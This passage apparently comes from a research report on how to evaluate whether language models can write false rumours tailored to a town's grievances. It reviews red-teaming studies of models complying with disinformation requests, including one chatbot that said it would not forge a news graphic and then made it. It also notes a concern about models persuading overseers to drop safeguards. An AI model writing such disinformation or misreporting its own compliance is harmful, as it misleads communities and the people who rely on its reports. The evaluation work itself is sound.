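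The generic text also has to be a fair comparison. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010) covers 12 experiments on messages tailored to how ready people were to exercise. In 10 of them, tailored messages led to more physical activity than a control message. These results show the benefit of tailoring only if the control messages were otherwise just as good.

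The tailoring gain also depends on the kind of mismatch. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) compared chatbot arguments pitched at a person's own level of financial sophistication with arguments pitched above or below it. Those pitched above it corrected misconceptions about as well as the matched ones. Likewise, if town B also had brown water, text A would do well there, and the tailoring gain would be close to zero even if the text fitted Eastmere perfectly. Evaluators should therefore choose towns that are similar in most ways but have different grievances.

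To find out what place names contribute, researchers can take a stock story unrelated to either grievance and make two versions, one with town A's streets and officials and one with town B's. *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005) describes a precedent, an experiment with 205 smokers. Highly personalized booklets, which Webb called "placebo tailored", did better than standard ones on readiness to quit and on progress toward quitting. If signs of personal attention can have that effect, names alone might raise a rumor's ratings.

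A human-written control shows whether the model does anything a person could not. Ideally, residents of each town write it for their neighbors. Caffier and colleagues similarly asked laypeople to write appeals that would persuade "someone like you" and offered $10 to those who wrote the ten most effective.

| Texts | A's text in A | A's text in B | B's text in A | B's text in B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
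| Model, fitted to the grievance | 58 | 46 | 44 | 54 | 11 |
| Stock story, place names only | 51 | 45 | 46 | 50 | 5 |
| Residents, fitted to the grievance | 55 | 47 | 46 | 52 | 7 |

If names add the same amount to any text, they account for 5 of the model's 11 points, and the grievance accounts for the other 6. Without this control, an evaluator would have attributed all 11 points to the grievance.

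The model's gain is also 4 points larger than the residents', but this lead could be due to chance, because with 200 readers per rating the margin of error on a difference between two gains is about 5 points. Only 2.5 points of the lead come from the intended towns, where the model's texts average 56 and the residents' texts 53.5. The other 1.5 points arise because the model's texts score lower than the residents' in the wrong town, which is of no use to someone trying to deceive Eastmere.

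### How much of a rumor is in the text

Even a large gain that remains after these controls covers only part of what makes rumors spread. Researchers at the Election Integrity Partnership drew on earlier work to list ten such factors, which can be sorted by where they come from.

| Source | Factors |
|---|---|
| The text | Familiarity, compelling evidence, emotional appeal, novelty, participation |
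| The situation | Uncertainty, low trust in official sources, significance |
| The network | Position in the social network, manipulation |

The boundaries are not sharp. Starbird and colleagues treat both familiarity and significance as part of the context, but a writer can make a rumor familiar by choosing to echo an old story. Significance could also count as either context or the writer's choice, since the writer chooses the subject but how much it matters depends on the town.

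The Partnership's version for election officials, *Rumoring Threat Framework for Election Officials* (Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues, 2022), gives a better idea of how a rumor's text relates to the situation it spreads in. It attaches two kinds of question to the factors, one about how vulnerable a place is and one about a specific rumor. Uncertainty and distrust have only questions about the place, while the two network factors have only questions about the rumor, such as who started it and whether fake accounts are pushing it.

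Four of the five factors in the text group have questions about both the rumor and the local population. For emotional appeal, for instance, officials consider both whether a rumor makes someone a villain and which people in their area could become villains. From the text alone, a judge model can identify that a claim blames the head of the water company, but not whether people in Eastmere already do. The fifth factor, novelty, has only a question about the rumor, but the answer depends on what people in the town have already heard.

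A test of the texts alone therefore covers at most five of the ten factors, each only in part. The list doesn't weight the factors, so covering five of them doesn't mean capturing half of a rumor's chance of spreading. Showing the texts to residents adds the situation to the test, but not the network. Evaluators should therefore record how uncertain and distrustful each town was at the time.

### What makes a grievance live

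A live grievance concerns events that are still unfolding, so evaluators have to attach a date to it. One possible rule is that a grievance is live on the day of the test if residents have recently raised it without prompting, some other record shows it well above its usual level, and it is still unresolved.

Suppose 31 percent of people surveyed in Eastmere mention the water when asked an open question about what worries them. If the water company also logs 140 complaints that month instead of the usual 12, and nobody has found the cause, the grievance is live. If the figures a year later are 3 percent and 15 complaints, it is no longer live, even if everyone still remembers it.

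This evidence has to come from outside the test. If a model guesses what a town is angry about, and the evaluator takes high ratings for its text as proof that the guess was right, the reasoning is circular, because the text may have done well for any of the reasons above. Surveys, news reports and complaint records are independent of the model, but each has gaps:

- Complaint records leave out people who have given up complaining.
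- News coverage depends on there being a newsroom. Starbird and colleagues point to the shrinking role of local media in small cities and rural areas, so a lack of coverage may not mean a lack of anger.
- A survey can itself remind people of a grievance just before they read a text about it. Researchers can avoid this by surveying different residents from those who rate the texts.

Two sources that agree are much better evidence than one.

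*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives the dates for each stage of its work on forecasting questions. Researchers gathered data on real-world events on January 27, 2025, ran the experiment on February 10, and settled the correct answers on February 24. A test of rumors could similarly record when evaluators measured the grievance, when the model wrote the rumor, and when residents read it.

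The date also affects which ability the test measures. *Beyond Belief* ties its false narratives to events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, so a model cannot have learned about those events in training. If the evaluator briefs the model on Eastmere's water, the test measures how well it writes for a known grievance. If the model has to search the web, the test also measures how well it finds out what people are angry about. A model that fails at the search might still do very well with a briefing, which an operator who lives nearby could easily supply.

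To keep the results comparable, Macko reused six false narratives from an earlier study, including claims about deaths after COVID-19 vaccination and about planes spraying chemicals. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a fixed list stops reflecting a population's current grievances over time, and old questions may also appear in the training data of newer models.

Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If the tailoring gain in Eastmere falls from 11 points to 4 over a year, the newer model may be worse at tailoring, or the town's water may have cleared. Evaluators can tell which by keeping the procedure fixed, updating the grievances, and also running an older model on the new questions. If the older model's gain has also fallen to 4, the drop is due to a change in the town.

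### Hard cases

A text may contain only true statements and still mislead, as the earlier example about Eastmere's brown water and the director's house sale does. It counts as a tailored rumor if residents draw the false conclusion more often than people in town B do. To test this, the evaluator has to write down the false conclusion in advance and ask readers in both towns whether they accept it. The gain could be unusually large for such texts, because Eastmere residents supply the missing accusation themselves, while readers elsewhere may see no point in the story.

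A national rumor with a local detail is harder to classify. If the detail is just a street name, the place-name control should produce the same gain, and the rumor is not tailored to a grievance. But the detail can also be a fact about how people voted, and swapping the county's name would not reproduce its effect. Starbird and colleagues expect an election rumor to reappear in places that use similar voting procedures, and give the example of claims about Sharpie pens bleeding through ballots. Such a claim works where voters were given those pens, because they can look at their own ballots. A national story therefore counts as tailored if it connects with something bothering people in a place and does better there for that reason.

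A rumor can also create the grievance it exploits. In 1954 most drivers around Seattle were not worried about their windshields until they heard about pits in the glass. Under the definition used here, the first reports were not tailored to that worry, because it did not exist yet. A later story blaming someone for the pits could have been tailored to it, even though the worry rested on a mistake. The definition requires that people held the grievance before they encountered the text, which is another reason to measure grievances first. It therefore leaves out an ability that could be more dangerous than tailoring, since an operator who can create a grievance does not need to find an existing one. A separate test could measure this ability by comparing people's worries before and after they read the text.

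### Ethical limits

The crossed design requires researchers to show people convincing falsehoods about a subject that already upsets them. *Unringing the bell*, which discusses experiments on false memory, explains that misinformation researchers usually have to deceive participants about a study's purpose and materials. Participants therefore cannot give fully informed consent, and some may leave with a harmful false belief.

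Researchers have found ways to tell participants more. The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used fictional everyday scenarios and told participants at the start that the study would explain some details only at the end. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) told participants that they might see persuasive information, and its researchers built a system that immediately flagged unsafe exchanges.

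A warning probably makes people more skeptical, but this is less of a problem for the crossed design than for a simple rating. If the warning lowers all four ratings by the same amount, the tailoring gain does not change. It would change if residents of Eastmere became especially suspicious of claims about their own water.

Afterwards, researchers have to debrief participants by telling them what was false. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard debriefing is not good enough for political subjects. Misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points, and after a standard debriefing it was still 8.4 points higher than among people who had seen no misinformation. Standard debriefings worked better for harmless myths, such as which way toilets flush in each hemisphere.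 A live grievance is more like the vaccine case because people already feel strongly about it.

Clayton and colleagues then tried a detailed fact-check immediately after the ratings and required people to click a button affirming that they had seen false information. This improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. They did not test how long the improvement lasted.

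Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, provide some evidence that the effects of a careful debriefing can last. They contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news about COVID-19 and then correcting it in detail. False beliefs and false memories had declined, and the small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. For ethical reasons everyone received the correction, so some of the decline may be ordinary forgetting. Many of the original participants also did not return. Even so, the results support detailed debriefing over a general statement that some content was false.

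Debriefing participants does not reach the people they have already told. This risk is greater with rumors than with most test materials, because people repeat a successful rumor.

Invented places avoid the problem, but their grievances are not live. Researchers can ask volunteers to imagine living in Eastmere, but none of them has spent months with brown water, so the result is not a tailoring gain in the sense defined here. Truthful texts are a better compromise. Caffier and colleagues told their writers to avoid false claims and could still compare matched with mismatched appeals. Evaluators could do the same with accurate notices about Eastmere's water and the other town's hospital. They could then measure, without creating a rumor, how well a model fits a text to a grievance, but they would have to assume that the skill carries over from honest texts to false ones.

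Publishing the materials is risky, and a tool that scores rumors may be riskier than any single text. *Beyond Belief* kept only false narratives that its judge model rated at least 0.60 for credibility, because it needed convincing examples for research on defenses. A propagandist could use a published scorer to pick out convincing rumors to spread.

How much this would help depends on how well the scores predict belief. Suppose someone generates 100 texts and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution, that text will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between scores and belief is 0.3, the chosen text will on average be 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, standard deviations more believable than a typical one. If the correlation is zero, choosing the highest score doesn't help. A scorer that predicts belief more accurately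 is therefore more useful to both evaluators and propagandists.

Researchers have made different choices about release. The code and replication materials for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) are public. Macko's generated texts are available only on request, for noncommercial research and under strict conditions. *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026) leaves open whether anyone should publicly release models trained to generate disinformation, and how to control such a release.

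The case for restricting release is stronger for rumors aimed at real towns than for general political arguments, because the rumors concern identifiable people and an ongoing dispute. Evaluators can publish the design, the controls and the gains, and withhold the rumors and the scorer. But outsiders could not then check whether the human-written texts were a fair comparison or whether the place-name control was as well written as the rest. Giving vetted researchers access to the texts, as Macko does on request, would let at least some of them check.

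## Whether models agree to write false claims, and what developers test for

The first premise is that models will write false claims aimed at a population on request. An evaluator can test this with only a model and a list of requests, and several published tests go no further. But a refusal rate measures only willingness, not the quality of the text. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 requests for a false story about Eastmere's brown water, but the five stories it writes convince most residents who read them. Another model refuses nothing, but all 100 of its stories quote a mayor who does not exist. An operator would choose the first model even though it refuses far more often.

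An operator needs only one model that cooperates. If nine out of ten models refuse every request and the tenth refuses none, the average refusal rate is 90 percent, but the operator can still use the tenth. The premise therefore depends less on the average refusal rate than on how well the best cooperative model writes.

### Sorting the answers

Evaluators commonly sort a model's answers under four labels. For a request to write a false story about Eastmere's water, they would mean roughly this:

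| Label | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Comply | A story that presents the false claim as true |
| Refuse | A statement that it will not write the story |
| Soft refusal | Something related but safer, such as advice on testing tap water, or the story with a warning that it is false |
| Incoherent | Broken or irrelevant text |

The third label is the most problematic. An operator can delete a warning in seconds, so a story with a warning may be as useful to the operator as full compliance, while advice on testing water is useless to them. Evaluators who merge the two will overestimate or underestimate how often the model complies.

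Some answers neither refuse the task nor do it. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, a judging model marked 266 of 2,268 texts as disagreeing with the false narrative the researchers had requested. All but 20 of these were refusals, and an evaluator who searched only for refusals would have counted those 20 as compliance.

Because there are often thousands of answers, researchers usually have a model assign the labels, and its errors can change the result a lot. Let p be the true share of answers that comply, s the share of compliant answers that the judge recognizes, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels compliant. Then:

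observed compliance = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 is adequate for a permissive model but badly misleading for a strict one. If a model really complies 60 percent of the time, the measured rate is 58 percent. If it really complies 2 percent of the time, the measured rate is 11.6 percent, nearly six times the true rate.

Evaluators can label a sample by hand, estimate s and f, and solve the equation for p. At low rates, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If f were really 0.08, an observed 11.6 percent would correspond to a true rate of 4.4 percent instead of 2. When a model rarely complies, it is safer for people to read every answer the judge labeled compliant, along with a sample of the rest.

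### Attempts to persuade

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, regardless of whether they succeed. They argue that an attempt that fails with one person may work on another, and that a model can make many attempts cheaply.

Their test is a three-round conversation in which one model, the persuader, is instructed to convince another of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user being persuaded, who starts out rejecting the statement, with a belief of at most 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judges whether each of the persuader's messages attempts to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals. The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and indisputably harmful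 statements, such as calls for violence.

Kowal and colleagues ran the test on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Every model argued for the harmless statements. The conspiracy theories are the category closest to false rumors, and only four models sometimes refused to argue for them: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On the indisputably harmful statements, those four and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in most.

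The researchers then asked GPT-4o to help directly with the same harmful acts. It refused all 100 requests, although it had tried to persuade the simulated user to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. An evaluator who tested only direct requests for help would have found no failures. Refusal training evidently did not extend from helping with harmful acts to persuading someone else to commit them, and an evaluator should not assume that it extends to rumors either.

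The exact rates depend on which model judges the conversations and which plays the user. Kowal and colleagues had five models judge the same conversations, and their estimates of how often GPT-4o attempted persuasion on harmful statements ranged from 56 to 65 percent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user, the range was 57 to 74 percent, and GPT-4o's refusals fell from 28 to 19 percent. The subject affected the rate more than the choice of judge or simulated user did. GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 48 percent of conversations about mass murder and 91 percent of those about torture.

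Three researchers also labeled a sample of messages by hand. GPT-4o's labels matched the label most of them chose 84 percent of the time overall and 77 percent of the time on the harmful statements. The researchers had left out plain refusals as too easy and deliberately included rare cases, so agreement on ordinary messages was probably higher.

The test does not measure how persuasive the messages were. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at a set intensity and asked the judge to estimate that intensity on a 100-point scale. The judge did little better than guessing and kept choosing certain values, such as 85, so the researchers kept to yes-or-no judgments. Developers have since replaced the tested models, but the difficulty of grading persuasion still matters for any test that uses a judge model to rank rumors.

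### Requests that name an audience

Two studies are closer to this report's subject because they asked models for false news stories adapted to particular readers. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities* requested stories in English for seven European audiences: conservatives, liberals, rural residents, urban residents, students, parents and seniors. Each of six models wrote 378 texts. The researchers counted refusals twice, first by searching for phrases typical of refusals and then by using a model as a judge.

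| Model | Refusals by phrase search | Refusals by judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 65% | 66% |
| Falcon 40B | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0% | 1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0% | 0% |

The two methods agreed on 97 percent of texts, but one counted more than twice as many refusals by Falcon as the other. Overall agreement can be high despite a large error for a single model, especially when most models rarely refuse.

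Elsewhere the researchers report that Gemma refused 152 of 378 requests, or 40 percent, which contradicts the table. The 152 most likely covers only requests that named an audience. A third of the requests named none, which leaves 252, and 152 out of 252 is 60 percent.

The results for Falcon and GPT-4o show why willingness and ability need separate scores. Both models usually complied with requests for false articles, but GPT-4o's articles were consistently well written and mostly well tailored to their audience, while Falcon produced more articles with no sign of tailoring than any other model. Falcon also left stray code and unfilled placeholders in some of its texts. The tailoring was judged by models and, for 109 texts, by five of the researchers, not by the intended readers.

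In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation, and Disinformation* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi, based on 324 false narratives and 150 imagined readers, each with a country, a generation and a political orientation. The models often complied with over 60 percent of requests, and xAI's Grok complied with over 90 percent. Grok and GPT fitted the text to all three of a reader's traits in over 80 percent of cases. Country was the easiest trait for the models to reflect, and generation was the hardest.

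All but one model refused more often when the imagined reader was Russian. Narratives about religion, health and crime also led to more refusals than others, as did some famous names, including Zelensky and Obama. A single refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of languages and subjects tested. Both studies also found that rewording a request can weaken refusals even when the false claim stays the same.

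Neither study shows what a model would do with a new local rumor. Claims about vaccine deaths or secret laboratories in Ukraine are famous, and fact-checkers had refuted them long before the tests, so models may well have been trained on the refutations. The seven-audience study acknowledges that models might behave differently with recent narratives. A request for a story about contaminated water in Eastmere could look like ordinary local journalism, and a model with no information about the town could not identify the claim as false.

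One way to test what a model's refusals depend on is to pair each false claim with a true one in the same style and label them as true or false in only half of the requests. If the model writes both stories without labels but refuses the false one when it is labeled, its refusals depend on information that a real operator would withhold. If it refuses both with or without labels, it is avoiding the subject, which would also stop residents from using it to write about a real leak. Similarly, in a test on UK elections, the few models that refused malicious requests also refused harmless ones.

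### Chatbots in August 2026

In August 2026 the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV tried to get four popular chatbots to produce fake news. It supplied the false claims and asked for images, either social media posts or screenshots of articles in the style of real news organizations. Schäfer's *Fake News* reports that there were eight claims, including the resignation of Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Russian declaration of war and election fraud. Most of the fakes imitated Tagesschau, Germany's main television news program, because CORRECTIV had already found such forgeries in circulation.

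Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT made nearly all of the requested images, most of them right away, and that its images were the most convincing. Gemini also complied readily, but its images contained visible errors. Copilot complied but added a small label to each image saying it was AI-generated. Meta AI produced something only once and would not include the false claim.

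ChatGPT would not imitate the *New York Times* or the BBC, but it readily imitated Tagesschau and the newspaper *Bild*. Gemini imitated all of them. OpenAI did not explain the difference to CORRECTIV. If safeguards protect well-known international brands better than national ones, they may protect small-town newspapers even less, but CORRECTIV did not test this.

In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that it could not make a graphic that imitated a real news brand and presented an unsupported claim as fact, but then made the graphic anyway. A judge that read only the text would label this answer a refusal, even though the model complied. Evaluators have to base the label on whatever the operator could use, which here is the image.

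CORRECTIV warned against treating the test as an overall verdict on the chatbots, since other requests or news brands could give different results. The test is also limited as evidence about rumors, because the testers wrote the claims and the chatbots supplied only the forged appearance. Still, such forgeries are a real threat. In late July, a forged Tagesschau report claiming a Russian link to an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade spread on four social networks while the attack was still recent news. Someone had apparently made it with ChatGPT.

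By contrast, one frontier model refused almost every time in experiments on persuading people of conspiracy theories, also reported in 2026. This shows that near-total refusal is technically possible for at least some kinds of request. Other developers' models comply because their developers have either failed to train them to refuse or chosen not to. The results do not prove that the model that refused is stricter than ChatGPT, because one test asked for a picture of a news post and the other for a sustained argument.

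Several similar-sounding tests measure how chatbots answer when people ask about a false claim, not whether they agree to write one. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on questions that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines. In a Brennan Center study described in *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026), text chatbots answering questions rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, though often with mistakes in the details, while image generators still produced convincing election fakes.

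A refusal rate of zero is a bad result when a test asks models to write disinformation, but it could be a good one when a test asks them questions. Declining to answer a question is safer than repeating a falsehood but less helpful than correcting it. The Decoder reported that the ten chatbots NewsGuard audited in August 2025 no longer declined to answer any questions. Claude repeated false claims in 10 percent of cases, ChatGPT in 40 percent, and Inflection's model, the worst performer, in almost 57 percent.

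### What developers count as a serious capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four categories, including persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three. Kowal and colleagues describe some of the company's tests. In one, people judged how persuasive the model's arguments were. Two others measured whether one model could get another to donate money or to say a particular word. None of these tests involved a particular population or its grievances.

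OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories in the April 2025 version of its framework. Under that version, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

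By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably cause severe harm. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

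The wording about interactions matters for rumors because people in Eastmere who hear a false story from a neighbor have never interacted with the model that wrote it. A test built around conversations would miss a model that is excellent at writing such stories but mediocre in conversation.

One argument against tracking persuasion as a severe risk is that tailored content needs the same distribution channels as any other content, such as influential accounts, and language models do little to provide them. The seven-audience study cites this argument, and therefore distinguishes a technology's potential for harm from the threat it poses in practice and examines only the potential. Persuasion also has many good uses, including helping people quit smoking and talking them out of conspiracy theories. A developer cannot easily remove a model's ability to persuade and keep these benefits, so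 rules about use may work better than a limit on capability.

On the other side, Kowal and colleagues point out that persuasion at scale is cheap and that later models will probably be more persuasive. They also list attempts to weaken human control of AI as a danger. A model that could persuade its overseers to drop their safeguards would make every other category of risk more serious. Tracking a category also commits a company to testing for it before release. Without that commitment, outsiders may learn about a new ability only after people have begun to misuse it.

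For local rumors, OpenAI's severity criterion is the hardest to meet. A false story about brown water might lead to a boycott or an assault, but probably not to thousands of deaths. The harm could be severe enough if one operator spread such rumors in a thousand towns, or if a rumor kept people from treatment during an epidemic, so the assessment depends largely on whether a developer counts the harm from one rumor or from a whole campaign. The measurability criterion is easier to meet because experiments can measure how far a text changes people's beliefs, although nobody has a reliable way to convert a change of 11 points on a plausibility scale into deaths or dollars. Even without a threshold for catastrophe, a developer could measure the tailoring gain and publish it with the model's other test results.

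### Models that anyone can download

Refusals protect best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can then watch for misuse, close accounts and correct weaknesses that researchers report. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, whose internal parameters are publicly available. The seven-audience study likewise states that no authority can effectively monitor how people use such models.

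Gemma refused 66 percent of the requests, the most of any model in that study, but this figure is for the version Google released. Gemma is open-weight, so users can change their copies. They can also choose another open-weight model, such as Mistral Nemo, which refused about 1 percent of the requests. Later safety training by Mistral Nemo's developer cannot affect copies that people downloaded in 2024.

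This makes the first premise true for at least some models, whatever the newest closed ones do. The InfoOps Bench results suggest that an operator has many such models to choose from. Strict refusals by the strongest models can still limit an operator to weaker ones. How much this protects people depends on how much better a strict model's text would be, if it didn't refuse, than the best text a cooperative model will write. To measure that difference, evaluators would have to show residents texts from both models, and the strict model's developer would have to supply a version without its refusals.

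## Whether local readers find the text credible

Even if a model writes a false story about Eastmere's water when asked, the town's residents may not believe it. Local credibility is how far people who live in a place accept a text about that place as true and as written by someone who knows it. A resident might accept one without the other, for example by believing a national newspaper article whose writer plainly knows nothing about the town, or by recognizing a post as a neighbor's but thinking the neighbor is wrong.

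Researchers more often measure fluency, humanness and factual accuracy about a place, which are easier to score. Fluency is how well a text reads, and humanness is the share of judgments in which readers label a machine-written text as human-written. Factual accuracy about a place covers its streets, officials and dates. A text can score well on all three and still not convince residents of Eastmere. If it calls a housing estate by the name on the map, which nobody in town uses, residents will take the writer for a stranger. A resident's post might convince everyone on the street even if it has misspellings and gets the age of the pipes wrong.

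### The DisElect study

The existing test closest to this premise comes from the Alan Turing Institute in London. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* examines whether models comply with requests to write election disinformation and whether people can tell the results from human writing. The design is still worth studying, although the scores are outdated because the 13 models range from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024).

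The researchers first built DisElect, a set of 2,200 malicious requests and 50 harmless questions about elections. The malicious requests cover four stages of an operation: a news article, the profile of a fake social media account, a post reacting to the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. Half concern voting in 50 randomly chosen British towns and include false claims, such as that the election date has changed or that library cards count as voter ID. The other half concern 50 members of Parliament and include claims such as that they misused campaign funds.

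Most models complied without any special wording. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10 percent of the requests in any part of the set. Across all models, the refusal rate was 12.4 percent for requests about politicians and 6.8 percent for those about voting. The three stricter models refused more often when asked for a right-wing voice, and more often for female politicians than for male ones. In the detailed results, Llama 2 and Gemma show the overlap mentioned earlier between refusing malicious and harmless requests, but Gemini does not. The researchers do not argue that models should refuse everything in the set, since many of the requests look innocent on their own.

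They then ran three experiments between March and June 2024, each with 780 people in the UK, or 2,340 in total. Each participant saw one model's texts mixed with human ones, 15 of each kind for every stage, and labeled each text as human or AI. The prompt appeared beside the texts, so participants knew what the writer had been asked to produce. The human texts came from another research team, not from propagandists, so a model that matched them wouldn't necessarily match a professional.

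Nine of the 13 models averaged above 50 percent humanness, with Llama 3 highest at 62 percent and Gemini next at 59. The study describes text above 50 percent as indiscernible from human writing. That threshold is misleading by itself, because readers who label 55 percent of a model's texts and 80 percent of the human texts as human can tell the two apart fairly well. Llama 3 and Gemini also pass the stricter test of comparison with the human texts that the same readers saw, since readers on average labeled these models' texts as human more often than they did the human texts. Newer models also tended to score higher, so humanness probably no longer separates the leading models of 2026 from each other or from people.

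### What the London experiment can show

Two of the experiments used a false claim about a politician. The third used a false claim that the date of local elections had changed, and all its participants lived in London.

| | Politician, left-wing voice | Politician, right-wing voice | London election date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice requested | Left-wing | Right-wing | Right-wing |
| Participants | UK, balanced left and right | UK, balanced left and right | London, leaning left |
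| Identifying details | Placeholders | Placeholders | Real place names |
| Mean humanness | 53% | 48% | 44% |

Ten of the 13 models did worst in the London experiment. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could affect the scores, so this result doesn't establish that models are weak at local detail and that residents notice.

Because the London texts used a right-wing voice, the fairer comparison is with the right-wing politician experiment, which reduces the gap from 9 points to 4. But the researchers left some refusals among the texts, and anyone can recognize a refusal as machine-written. Llama 2's refusals lowered the average in both right-wing experiments, while Gemma's show up clearly only in the politician experiment. Removing the refusals might therefore widen the gap again.

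The participants' politics have the opposite effect. In the London experiment, the odds that a participant labeled a text human rose by 12 percent for each standard deviation further right the participant was. If the London sample was half a standard deviation further left than a balanced one (an invented figure), that would account for about 1.4 of the 4 points.

Readers also had less to check in the politician experiments, where placeholders replaced the politician's name, party and constituency, so a model was not penalized for getting the constituency wrong. An announcement about an election date also leaves less room for variety than a scandal does. Participants saw 15 texts by the same model at each stage, and the more alike a model's texts were, the less human they seemed. This link was strongest in London, with a correlation of −0.65. Readers there may have been reacting to repetition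 rather than to ignorance of the city, and a resident who sees a single post would not notice the repetition.

The London gap could therefore reflect weak local knowledge, but it is poor evidence for it. A cleaner experiment would change only the place and keep the claim, the voice and the readers the same. It would also ask participants whether they would have believed the posts. Nobody asked them that here, and they knew that everything they read was fictional. Recognizing a post as AI-written is different from disbelieving it, so a Londoner could label one correctly and still have gone to vote on the wrong day if the post had been real.

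### What models know about a place

A more direct approach is to ask models about places. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from census data, local news and local Reddit forums. The best model scored 56.8 percent on questions with non-numerical answers. On numerical questions, where an answer had to fall within 2 percent of the true figure, no model exceeded 15.5 percent. The numerical score matters less here, because a rumor about brown water rarely depends on the county's exact median income.

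With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 56.8 percent on the non-numerical questions, but GPT-4.1 fell from 47.0 to 35.6. The paper's headline gain of 13.6 points for Gemini is too high because it compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's own gain from search is 4.3 points.

Newer systems know much more about current events if they can search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Every day they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90 percent correctly, and the best reached 95.6 percent. With search turned off, accuracy on the questions about the US and Canada fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51 and 61 percent. Random guessing would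 score 20 percent. A model working from memory can evidently guess a good deal about a continuing story, but it needs search or a briefing to know what happened this week, and tailoring a rumor to a live grievance depends on such recent information.

These scores overstate how well the models would write rumors. A model writing a rumor has no answer options to choose from, and when Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 71. The BBC is also easy to find online, unlike a small town's weekly newspaper.

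Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. The models wrote good Hindi but often relied on English sources that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but models gave the 10 to 12 percent figure from English reports. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "globally plausible but locally wrong". Many of the Hindi failures involved village incidents, local administration or remarks by little-known people. Part of the gap may come from the test, since all the queries came from servers in the United States.

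Even users inside a country can get search results that favor foreign sources. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with three search engines on 1,901 news events in nine countries. For local users, 41.3 percent of the news that the search engines returned was domestic, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. This comparison counts sources and does not measure the quality of the models' answers. The paper also cites an experiment in which search made Gemini slightly more accurate about other cultures but did not make its stories feel more culturally familiar, so looking up facts may not be enough to make a text sound local.

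Models can also repeat an outsider's mistakes. When Suzgun and colleagues put a false detail into questions about real events, GPT-5 accepted it 64 percent of the time, and the model that did best accepted it 20 percent of the time. An operator who misremembers which company supplies Eastmere's water may get a polished story about the wrong company. An evaluator who always gives the model a correct briefing would miss this failure.

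### Errors that give an outsider away

Residents judge a text by more than its facts. The best evidence on what they notice comes from *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), which had 108 residents of 71 places in India mark the errors in stories set in their own city, town or village. They read 540 stories by six models, in English and 13 Indian languages, and found errors in 88 percent of them, with an average of 5.4 per story.

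Before that, 24 other participants read stories by GPT-4 and explained what seemed wrong. Their comments show how writers can reveal that they don't know a place. The Eastmere examples are invented equivalents.

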